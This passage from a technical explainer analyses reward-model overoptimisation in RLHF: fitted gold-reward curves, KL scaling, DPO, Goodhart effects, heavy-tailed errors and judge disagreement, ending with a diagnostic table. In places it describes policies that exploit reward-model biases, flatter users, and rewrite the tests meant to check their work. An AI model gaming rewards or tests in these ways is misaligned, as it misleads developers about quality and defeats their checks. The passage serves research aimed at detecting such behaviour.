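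The gold score rises, falls and rises again. The gold model scores "pothole" above "sponge", the riddle's usual answer, so its scores do not always match a person's.

### Where the curves peak

The turning point follows from setting the slope of each formula to zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd. The peak is therefore at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd ln d, with slope α − β ln d − β. This is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

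d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

As an invented example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, with gains measured in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
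| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = 1/0.4 = 2.5, or about n = 1,400 draws per prompt, but 16 draws already achieve 79% of the maximum gain and 256 achieve 98%. Past the peak, the gain falls slowly as n increases. It would return to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws per prompt.

A small error in β moves the estimated peak a long way. The peak would be near n = 475 if β were 0.22, and near n = 6,100 if β were 0.18. But the curve is so flat near the peak that a developer who used n = 1,400 in either case would lose only about 1% of the available gain. The estimate of the peak's height is therefore more reliable than the estimate of its position.

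The peak is more sensitive to the coefficients in reinforcement learning, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats. Raising β by 10% moves the peak to 13 nats, and lowering it by 10% moves it to 35. With the original values, the gain returns to zero at 148 nats, and one of Stiennon and colleagues' policies reached 250.

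### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for all sizes, and only β fell as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a given size of reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, halving β while keeping α fixed doubles the peak gain, which then occurs at four times the KL divergence.

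More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss.

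Policy size made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

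### Why gains start out proportional to √KL

Bai and colleagues had already noticed that the preference model's score rises almost linearly with √KL through much of training, and they explained this with a short argument about small changes to the policy.

Suppose training moves the policy a small amount ε away from the reference model. Nobody had optimised the reference model for this reward, so it is unlikely to sit at a peak, and the reward changes roughly in proportion to the move: reward gain ≈ kε. The KL divergence behaves differently. It is zero when ε = 0 and can never be negative, so ε = 0 is the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. It therefore grows with the square of the move: KL ≈ cε². Solving for ε and substituting gives

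reward gain ≈ (k/√c) × √KL

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in probability. If a model answers "yes" half the time, raising that to 60% gives a divergence of 0.020 nats from the original model. Raising it to 70%, twice the change, gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much.

Bai and colleagues inferred that most of their training stayed within the range where this approximation works, even with policies tens of nats from the reference model. The divergence is summed over all the tokens (word fragments) in an answer, so 50 nats over 200 tokens is only a quarter of a nat per token. They suggested using the relation to predict roughly how far a policy must move to reach a given score. Because policies of different sizes followed roughly parallel lines, they also suggested that a small model's training run might be used to forecast a larger one's.

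The argument applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward, each with its own slope. Choi and colleagues worked out what the slope depends on. They considered an idealised form of optimisation that takes a fixed set of items and gives more weight to those with higher proxy scores. For light optimisation, the gain in human ratings is approximately

A√KL + B × KL

where A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B describes how the curve bends. Since d² = KL, this has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. If that correspondence held exactly, the invented α = 1 would mean a correlation of about 0.7 between proxy and gold.

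Choi and colleagues tested the formula on existing datasets of human ratings. For one set of machine-written summaries, they used one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' scores as the gold standard. They estimated A and B from 30% of the summaries and predicted the gain on the rest. At 0.1 nats, the average gain was 0.215 rating points and the average prediction error was 0.017. These human ratings support the early part of the curve, but the tests covered very light optimisation, since even best-of-2 moves 0.19 nats if there are no ties. Choi and colleagues also caution that a negative B shows gains slowing down but doesn't establish that quality will eventually fall.

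### Comparing optimisation methods

KL divergence works well as an axis for a single method, but it can't show which of two methods has optimised more. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning methods such as PPO reach a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n does. In Gao and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning peaked and declined at higher KL than best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the reference model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

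KL is a flawed measure of optimisation because it counts every change to the policy, whether or not the change affects the reward. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with "Certainly", which the reference model does 5% of the time, and changes nothing else. Its divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, about the same as best-of-54, yet its answers are no better. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

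Choi and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model directly on comparisons and scored the results with a reward model that was not used in training. At an average divergence of about 0.04 nats, the gain in score was roughly half what their idealised reweighting achieved at the same divergence.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward avoids this difficulty when both methods optimise the same reward model, because the horizontal axis then shows the score that both are meant to raise. Gao and colleagues' two methods looked much more alike on this plot. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. The plot also shows how much gold reward changes with each extra point of proxy reward. However, it can't replace the KL curve for forecasting, because Gao and colleagues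 found no satisfactory formula for how proxy reward grows.

Wang and colleagues reduce the same comparison to one number, the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

Both gains are measured in standard deviations. The index is 0 if gold reward has risen as fast as proxy reward, 1 if gold reward hasn't risen at all, and above 1 if it has fallen below its starting level. In one of their runs, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. An index below 1 doesn't rule out overoptimisation, since a policy's gold reward can decline from its peak and still be higher than the reference model's.

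### Methods with no separate reward model

Some methods tune the policy on comparisons without training a reward model first. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, where β is the weight of the penalty, as in the first section, and not Gao and colleagues' coefficient. Rearranging the formula gives the score that any policy implies:

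r(answer) = β × ln( policy(answer) / reference(answer) ) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this implied score into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy to predict people's choices, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation occurs even without a separate proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty weights and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after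 a quarter of one pass through the data, so the decline began before the model had seen any comparison twice.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that policy size hardly mattered. The findings probably differ because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models are less prone to overoptimisation.

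Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to the win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't show which of the two formulas is right. *RePO* (2025) fits the reinforcement learning formula to another method's win rates after replacing √KL with the average margin by which the policy favours preferred answers over rejected ones. Since the formula also works with this different variable, it may be a flexible description of curves that rise and then fall rather than a law about KL divergence.

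Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points, and a small dip in one curve could be chance. The curves for all the methods, sizes and penalties together are stronger evidence than any one curve. Rafailov and colleagues also saw similar curves with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Bai and colleagues' conversation data.

Training statistics did not predict the decline. Among models of the same size, the implied score's accuracy on comparisons had no visible relation to the win rate. One difficulty is that comparisons constrain only the answers that appear in them. Suppose people split evenly between answers A and B. DPO's training loss is then equally low for a policy that gives each answer half the time and for one that nearly always gives a third answer that nobody compared.

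### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain is of the order of

√( min( log M, K ) )

Their theoretical model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no policy can gain more than

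σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof sets two separate limits, one of which comes from the KL budget, K. The reference policy picks answers without regard to their reward, so it earns the average. A policy can do better only if its choices depend on the rewards, and K limits how strongly they can. A standard inequality from information theory shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).

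The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than find the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers lets a policy achieve a fixed fraction of the bound.

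Suppose that σ = 1, p is one in a thousand and M is 100,000. Then ln(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, so a KL budget above 5.3 nats can't raise the maximum gain above 3.3. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget to 7.6 nats and the maximum gain to 3.9, an increase of only 20%.

To test the relation with M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For ten amounts of data, they recorded the highest gold gain at any n up to 8,192 and fitted curves to those peaks. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that ideal KL-penalised training would produce.

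Noisy labels, which imitate inconsistent judges, gave slightly worse fits. With these labels and the smallest proxy, log M fit marginally better than √log M (95.4% against 95.1% for best-of-n, and 94.9% against 94.7% for reweighting), but neither difference was statistically significant. With noise-free labels and the two larger proxies, √log M was significantly better.

These experiments are good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. As the number of comparisons M increases from 600 to 300,000, ln M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range √ln M is almost a linear function of ln M, so it is hard to tell which fits better. The number of prompts also grew with M, from two to 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from a wider range of prompts.

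The theory explains why quality rises and levels off, but not why it falls. The upper bound rises with K until K reaches ln(1 + 2pM) and then stays flat, which allows quality either to stay level or to drop beyond that point. Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation, but the theorem shows only that the extra budget can't raise the maximum gain.

The proxy in their construction gives each answer its expected gold reward, given all the comparisons. For any policy that chooses answers using those comparisons, average gold reward equals average proxy reward, so raising the proxy reward can't lower quality. Quality can fall only with a worse proxy, which overrates some answers and so leads the policy to favour them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their own curves mainly to proxies failing on answers unlike those in their training data.

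### A fall or a plateau

Several groups have repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same pattern, with the true reward improving for a while and then often declining. Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 million and 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. They also found overoptimisation, which shrank but didn't disappear over four rounds of retraining.

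*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a best-of-n sweep up to n = 405, or 5 nats, with three kinds of reward model. The proxy scores rose for all three. The standard Bradley–Terry model gave its selected answers the highest proxy scores of the three, but the gold model gave those answers the lowest scores, so a developer who chose a reward model by proxy score would have picked the worst one.

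Wang and colleagues found that gold reward levelled off while proxy reward kept rising, instead of falling as it had in other studies. They trained policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, averaged two 8-billion-parameter gold models, and used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, with no statistically significant drop. Across their main runs, it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift. In exploratory runs with other penalty weights, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations under a weak penalty and by no more than 0.007 under stronger ones. The penalty would explain why their result differs from that of Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, but the evidence for this comes from very few runs.

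Their best-of-n results do match Gao and colleagues' finding that more training data helps. At n = 64, the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gold gain fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. A developer should therefore look at the measured points before fitting a formula. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula has a peak for any positive α and β, so fitting it to a curve that has only begun to flatten will produce a peak beyond the data. In the worked example, a developer who had measured only up to n = 256 would have seen quality rise at every step. The estimated peak near n = 1,400 would be a forecast. To check it,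 the developer would have to draw several thousand answers to each prompt and have the judge compare those selected on either side of the peak.

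## Finding out why quality falls while the score rises

A developer who sees the curve of judged quality rise and then fall can tell that the score has stopped tracking quality, but not why. The right fix depends on the cause, since more comparison data may correct some faults but not others.

Gao and colleagues discuss the possible reasons under Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), which has four kinds of effect. For reward models, these are:

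- regressional: high scores go partly to good answers and partly to answers that the reward model happens to overrate;
- extremal: optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores mean less;
- causal: the score goes up with a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it;
- adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the reward model.

All four start from an error in the reward model. Judged quality can also fall when the reward model is as accurate as possible, either because a higher average score may not bring a higher win rate or because the judges disagree.

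### Selection on noise

Suppose the score of an answer is its quality X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with quality. Some answers then score highly because they are good, and others because the error favours them. Choosing the highest score selects for both. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the average quality of answers with score s is

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

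E is the average and Var is the variance. The final fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. It is also how much quality rises with each extra point of score.

When quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. The table shows what best-of-n would achieve in that case if quality and noise each had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| n | Average score | Average quality |
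|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

A developer who treats the score as a measure of quality will overestimate quality by 2.29 points at n = 1,000, but quality still rises at every step. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of quality, each additional point of score would add a tenth of a point of quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that this effect alone cannot explain their curves, because their gold scores did fall. Either the noise had a different distribution or there was another cause.

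If noise of this kind is the only cause, a plot of judged quality against score follows a straight line with a slope below one. If the line bends downwards, there is another cause. With normally distributed noise alone, Wang, Du and colleagues' capture index would have stayed constant during training. It rose, so noise can explain at most part of the shortfall in gold reward.

The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* provides the basis for a stricter test. If the error is independent of quality, selecting for high scores cannot push average quality below its starting level, whatever the error's distribution. Given the same error, a better answer scores higher than a worse one, so selection never favours the worse one. If judged quality drops below the reference model's, either the error depends on quality or training has damaged the answers in some way unrelated to the score. One of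 these must be true in the egg example, where the win rate falls from 49% to 30%. If quality has fallen from its peak but is still above its starting level, the test is inconclusive.

### Errors with heavy tails

The distribution of the noise matters because the result of strong optimisation depends on the rarest errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws, which describe things like city sizes and large financial losses, have heavy ones.

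In this invented example, half of all answers are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). The score is quality plus an independent error, and the developer keeps only answers that score above some threshold. The table shows what share of the kept answers are good under three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above z is 1/z³.

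| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99% | 73% | 51% |

To score above 10, a bad answer needs an error above 10 and a good answer needs one above 9. Under the normal distribution, an error above 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than one above 9, so nearly every answer that passes is good. Under the power law, it is 27% rarer, so good and bad answers pass almost equally often. The power law therefore makes quality rise and then fall even though error and quality are unrelated.

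El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, obtain the same three outcomes when quality varies continuously. They also estimate roughly how selective a developer can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.99, selecting fewer than about the top 14% of candidates (roughly best-of-7) may already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

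Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Under the power law above, raising the chance of an error above 10 from 0.1% to 10% adds about 1.3 points to the average score and 0.37 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 points but only 0.013 nats. In both cases the gain comes entirely from error. Training may never find such a policy, but the penalty does not rule it out.

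Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The larger model's scores for the written texts looked roughly normal, but its scores for the random strings were harder to classify. They also searched automatically for strings with very high scores, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write the ones they found. Producing the best string 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

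A developer can run a simple version of this check by choosing a series of thresholds and calculating, for each one, how far the answers that score above it exceed it on average. As the threshold rises, this average excess shrinks if the distribution is normal, stays constant if it is exponential, and grows in proportion to the threshold if it is a power law. The theory concerns errors rather than scores, so it is better to subtract a gold score first if one exists. Even without one, light-tailed scores are good evidence of light-tailed errors, because a heavy tail in the error would normally appear in the score too.

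Two small reward models are weak evidence about reward models in general. But if their tails are typical, heavy-tailed noise isn't the usual reason for overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves to errors that depend on quality, though they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones.

### When the error depends on quality

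Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which presents an earlier version of this theory, mostly objected to its assumption that error and quality are independent. One commenter pointed out that an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not if it is full of skilful psychological manipulation, so the expert's error depends on what the proposal contains. The reply to another critic concedes that extremal effects are probably more important overall. The post was meant to show that optimisation can fail even without them.

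That critic also thought "catastrophic" was too strong a word for quality that returns to where it started. The reply was that the word echoes the machine-learning term "catastrophic forgetting", and that a developer would consider it a bad outcome if alignment training left a model no better aligned than before.

The result can change completely if the reward model's errors are not independent of quality. The post gives an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, and no errors on the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the very highest scores belong to middling answers with large errors, because an excellent answer's score can't exceed its quality. As selection gets stronger,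 average quality therefore settles at one standard deviation above its starting level, the top of the middling range. (The post suggests that it settles at zero, but middling answers near the top of the range need smaller errors to reach a high score.) If errors on every answer had the same distribution as those on middling answers, quality would have kept rising, so here a more accurate reward model gives a worse result.

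El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that average quality can fall without limit if the error's tail is heaviest for the worst answers. This can happen even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality.

Not all dependence is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the noise formula to errors that are correlated with quality. If the two are jointly normal, each extra point of score eventually brings

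(Var(X) + Cov) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 × Cov)

points of quality, where Cov is the covariance of quality and error. The top of this fraction is the covariance between quality and the score itself. As long as better answers tend to score higher, it is positive and quality keeps rising. So a correlation between error and quality is not enough to produce a turning point. In models like these, a rise followed by a fall needs either a heavy tail or an error whose relation to quality changes as scores get higher.

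### Answers unlike the training data

A reward model learns from comparisons of ordinary answers, but optimisation can move the policy towards answers that are rare or absent in those comparisons. Gao and colleagues expect this extremal effect to be the main reason for the fall in their curves, though they did not test the explanation separately. Larger reward models may extrapolate better, which would fit their finding that β, the coefficient for how quickly gains erode, shrinks as reward models grow.

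Length, for example, can involve both causal and extremal effects. Suppose that answers in the training comparisons contain one useful fact per 100 words and are at most 400 words long. Counting words predicts people's choices as well as counting facts does, so the reward model learns to give one point per 100 words. A policy that lengthens its answers from 200 to 400 words by adding two facts gains two points of score and two of quality.

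Now suppose the policy has no more facts to add. Padding the answer to 600 words raises the score by two points but doesn't improve quality, because longer answers in the training data were better only because they contained more facts. This is the causal effect, and Gao and colleagues expect it to act much like noise, so that quality falls short of the score without declining. At 1,000 words the score rises by another four points, but readers have to hunt for the facts and like the answer less. The training comparisons included no answers of this length, so the reward model never learned that length could do harm. Gao and colleagues report that, in other experiments, their optimised policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

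Policies learn such features early because doing so takes only a small divergence from the reference model. If the reference model does something with probability p, doing it every time takes ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence. Using bullet points in every answer takes 1.2 nats if the reference model already uses them in 30% of its answers, while always getting a hard question right takes 4.6 nats if the reference model gets it right 1% of the time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same incentive to produce surface features that have come to stand for quality, since they are easier to produce than better reasoning. It lists wordiness, deference, formatting and an authoritative tone among the features that policies exploit.

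*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* traces these features to human judgments, which are noisy and differ from person to person, and to neural networks, which readily learn shortcuts that happen to predict the labels.

The resulting errors can be substantial. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter, most of Soumik's model judges chose markdown more often than people did, and Wahi's automated judge passed far more explanations once they used the vocabulary it favoured. Flattery is different because people reward it too, so a reward model that favours flattery may have learned its training data well. Optimising against that reward model can raise judged quality, so the quality curve shows no fall, while taking the language model further from what its developer wants. This may have happened with the GPT-4o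 update. Confidence is a similar problem when judges don't check facts, because a sound argument and an invented one will get the same score if they look alike to the judge.

To find out whether a feature causes quality or merely accompanies it, a developer can change only that feature and compare the change in score with the change in judges' preferences. For example, the developer can pad an answer without adding information, convert prose to bullet points, or remove the hedges from a wrong answer. To test for agreement, the developer can keep the answer the same and reverse the opinion that the user states in the prompt. If the score of a factual answer follows the user's opinion, the policy can exploit this by agreeing with the user. Correlations in existing data can't show which features cause quality, since in the length example the number of words and the number of facts predict it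 equally well.

A second test is to measure the reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons from several points along the curve. Accuracy will drop somewhat even if the reward model's errors are pure noise, because the selected answers are close in quality and errors make up more of the difference between their scores. But independent normal noise cannot push accuracy below 50%, so a reward model that ranks the optimised policy's answers wrongly more than half the time, as in the egg example, has a systematic fault.

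A high overall correlation offers little protection, because a measure can work well across most options and fail badly at the one that optimisation selects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed this with a deliberately simple simulation of a recommendation system whose developers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. They drew 100,000 settings for the system and compared the satisfaction that developers would predict with the satisfaction that users would get. The correlation was 0.8, but the setting with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, gave users only 986, while the best available setting would have given them 56,539.

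Adversarial effects would be harder to diagnose from a curve. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that their fitted formulas might no longer hold once models could. The survey describes policies that exploit a particular judge's biases, and agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. A sudden jump in score that breaks a smooth trend is a reason to read the answers that produced it.

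### A higher average and fewer wins

Even with a perfect reward model, developers would still have to choose what to maximise. Reinforcement learning usually raises the average score, but judges usually pick the better of two answers, so the model with the higher average score may not be the one judges prefer more often.

Suppose model A scores 12 on 30% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while model B scores 3 on every prompt. A's average is 3.6 and B's is 3.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a judge prefers A is

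0.3 × logistic(12 − 3) + 0.7 × logistic(0 − 3) = 0.3 × 0.9999 + 0.7 × 0.047 = 0.333

A has the higher average score but loses two comparisons in three. The logistic function levels off, so a nine-point lead gives only a slightly higher win rate than a three-point lead, which already gives 95%. If A's best scores rose from 12 to 20, its average would rise to 6.0, but its win rate would hardly change.

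A policy can drift in this direction when training has to trade some prompts off against others, for instance because the KL penalty limits how much the policy can change. Training then favors the prompts where scores can rise most, even if judges already prefer the policy's answers there. Without such limits, the conflict disappears. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the policy with the highest average score also has the highest win rate against every opponent, because it gives the best answer to every prompt. Best-of-n with a correct reward model also avoids the conflict, because it raises the score on each prompt separately.

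A simple calculation can test for this cause without a judge. The reward model scores the policy's and the opponent's responses to the same prompts, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts each pair of scores into a win probability. The average of these probabilities is the predicted win rate. If it falls while the policy's average score rises, the problem is in the objective. If it rises while the judges' win rate falls, the problem is in the reward model or the judges.

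One response is to train on the win rate directly. Zhang and Ranganath argue for this because any improvement in the objective is then an improvement in how often judges prefer the model's answers. A higher average score doesn't guarantee this, even under the Bradley–Terry assumption, because a model can score higher on average than another and still lose most comparisons with it. The win rate doesn't depend on that assumption, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* explains that a developer can estimate it without the assumption if the existing comparisons cover the kinds of answer the policy gives.

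Another argument is that comparisons give very little information about large score gaps. Under Bradley–Terry, a response that trails by six points wins about one comparison in 400, and one that trails by nine wins about one in 8,100. Telling these gaps apart would take thousands of comparisons, although the difference greatly affects an average score. A reward model can therefore have a large squared error and still pick nearly all the winners correctly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) accordingly proposes judging a reward model by how often it picks the wrong winner instead of by the squared error of its scores.

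Some of the objections are practical. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of conversations, with a separate model as the judge. On each set they tried 36 combinations of objective, penalty weight and method of estimating preferences. No objective consistently did best. On Bai and colleagues' conversation data with an ordinary reward model, training on average score produced win rates of 55% to 70% against the reference model, depending on the penalty, and training on win rate produced 52% to 70%. Giving the training process the judge's own preference probabilities didn't reliably help either. The best predictor of a run's win rate was how far training had reduced its loss, so the choice of objective mattered less than how well the optimisation worked.

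Whether to maximize win rate or average reward also depends on what the developer values. Win rate ignores the size of an improvement, and a developer might reasonably prefer a model that is outstanding on 30% of prompts to one that is always adequate. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a policy chosen to win comparisons generally differs from one chosen for average reward, even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. If the data follow Bradley–Terry, a developer can count the margin of each win instead of its probability, and the two policies coincide again. In the example, the developer would then choose A.

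### Judges who disagree

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) assigns each answer a separate reward for each user, whereas this section has so far treated quality as a single quantity. The paper defines the goal as the average reward over users, which a single score can at best approximate.

Suppose 60% of judges like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones, and that each judge picks their preferred style 90% of the time. Together they choose the brief answer in 58% of comparisons, so the reward model gives brief answers a slightly higher score. The reference model writes each style half the time. With enough optimisation, the policy writes only brief answers, however small the difference in score. Its win rate against the reference model is then 70% among the first group of judges and 30%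 among the second. The overall rate is 54%, which looks like a modest success even though the second group usually prefers the reference model's answers.

If the developer evaluates the policy with a different panel, 60% of whom like detail, the overall win rate is 46%. Judged quality has fallen even though the reward model correctly learned its own labellers' preferences. Random inconsistency, by contrast, pulls every win rate towards 50% and does not move the peak.

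Some disagreements rule out any satisfactory score. If three equal groups of judges rank three answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then two-thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use preferences of this form to show the difficulty in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Under Bradley–Terry, a two-thirds preference needs a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would therefore have to add up to about 2.08, but for any three scores they add up to zero. The best-fitting single score rates all three answers equally and predicts an even split for every pair.

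A larger reward model won't fix comparisons that form a cycle, where judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts: the information it loses by treating different answers as the same, and the inconsistency in judges' comparisons that no single score can fit. Representing the answers in more detail reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it separates answers whose comparisons form a cycle. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and MT-Bench, the total loss from both parts was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand optimisation better, but their experiments did not test this problem, because one gold model produced all the labels and its scores can never form a cycle.

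Detecting disagreement requires several judges per comparison, which most preference datasets lack. With several judges, the developer can check whether the same people keep departing from the majority in the same direction, and calculate the win rate separately for each group. To look for cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), the developer needs judges to compare all three pairs among the same three answers.

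### From symptom to cause

Several causes can operate at once, so a positive result on one check doesn't exclude the others.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Quality keeps rising, but by a constant fraction of the gain in score | Selection on noise | Plot quality against score and look for a straight line |
| Quality falls back towards its starting level while a few answers get extreme scores | Heavy-tailed error | See whether the average excess over a threshold grows with the threshold |
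| Quality falls, perhaps below its starting level, as answers become longer or more formatted | Exploited features outside the training data | Change one feature at a time, and retest the reward model on the new answers |
| Average score rises while the win rate predicted from the same scores falls | Average score used in place of win rate | Compare the scores prompt by prompt |
| The overall win rate barely moves, or changes with the panel of judges | Disagreement among judges | Collect several verdicts per pair and split them by group |
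| The score jumps suddenly | Manipulation of the reward model or its tests | Read the answers behind the jump |

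## Deciding when to stop and how to gain more before the fall

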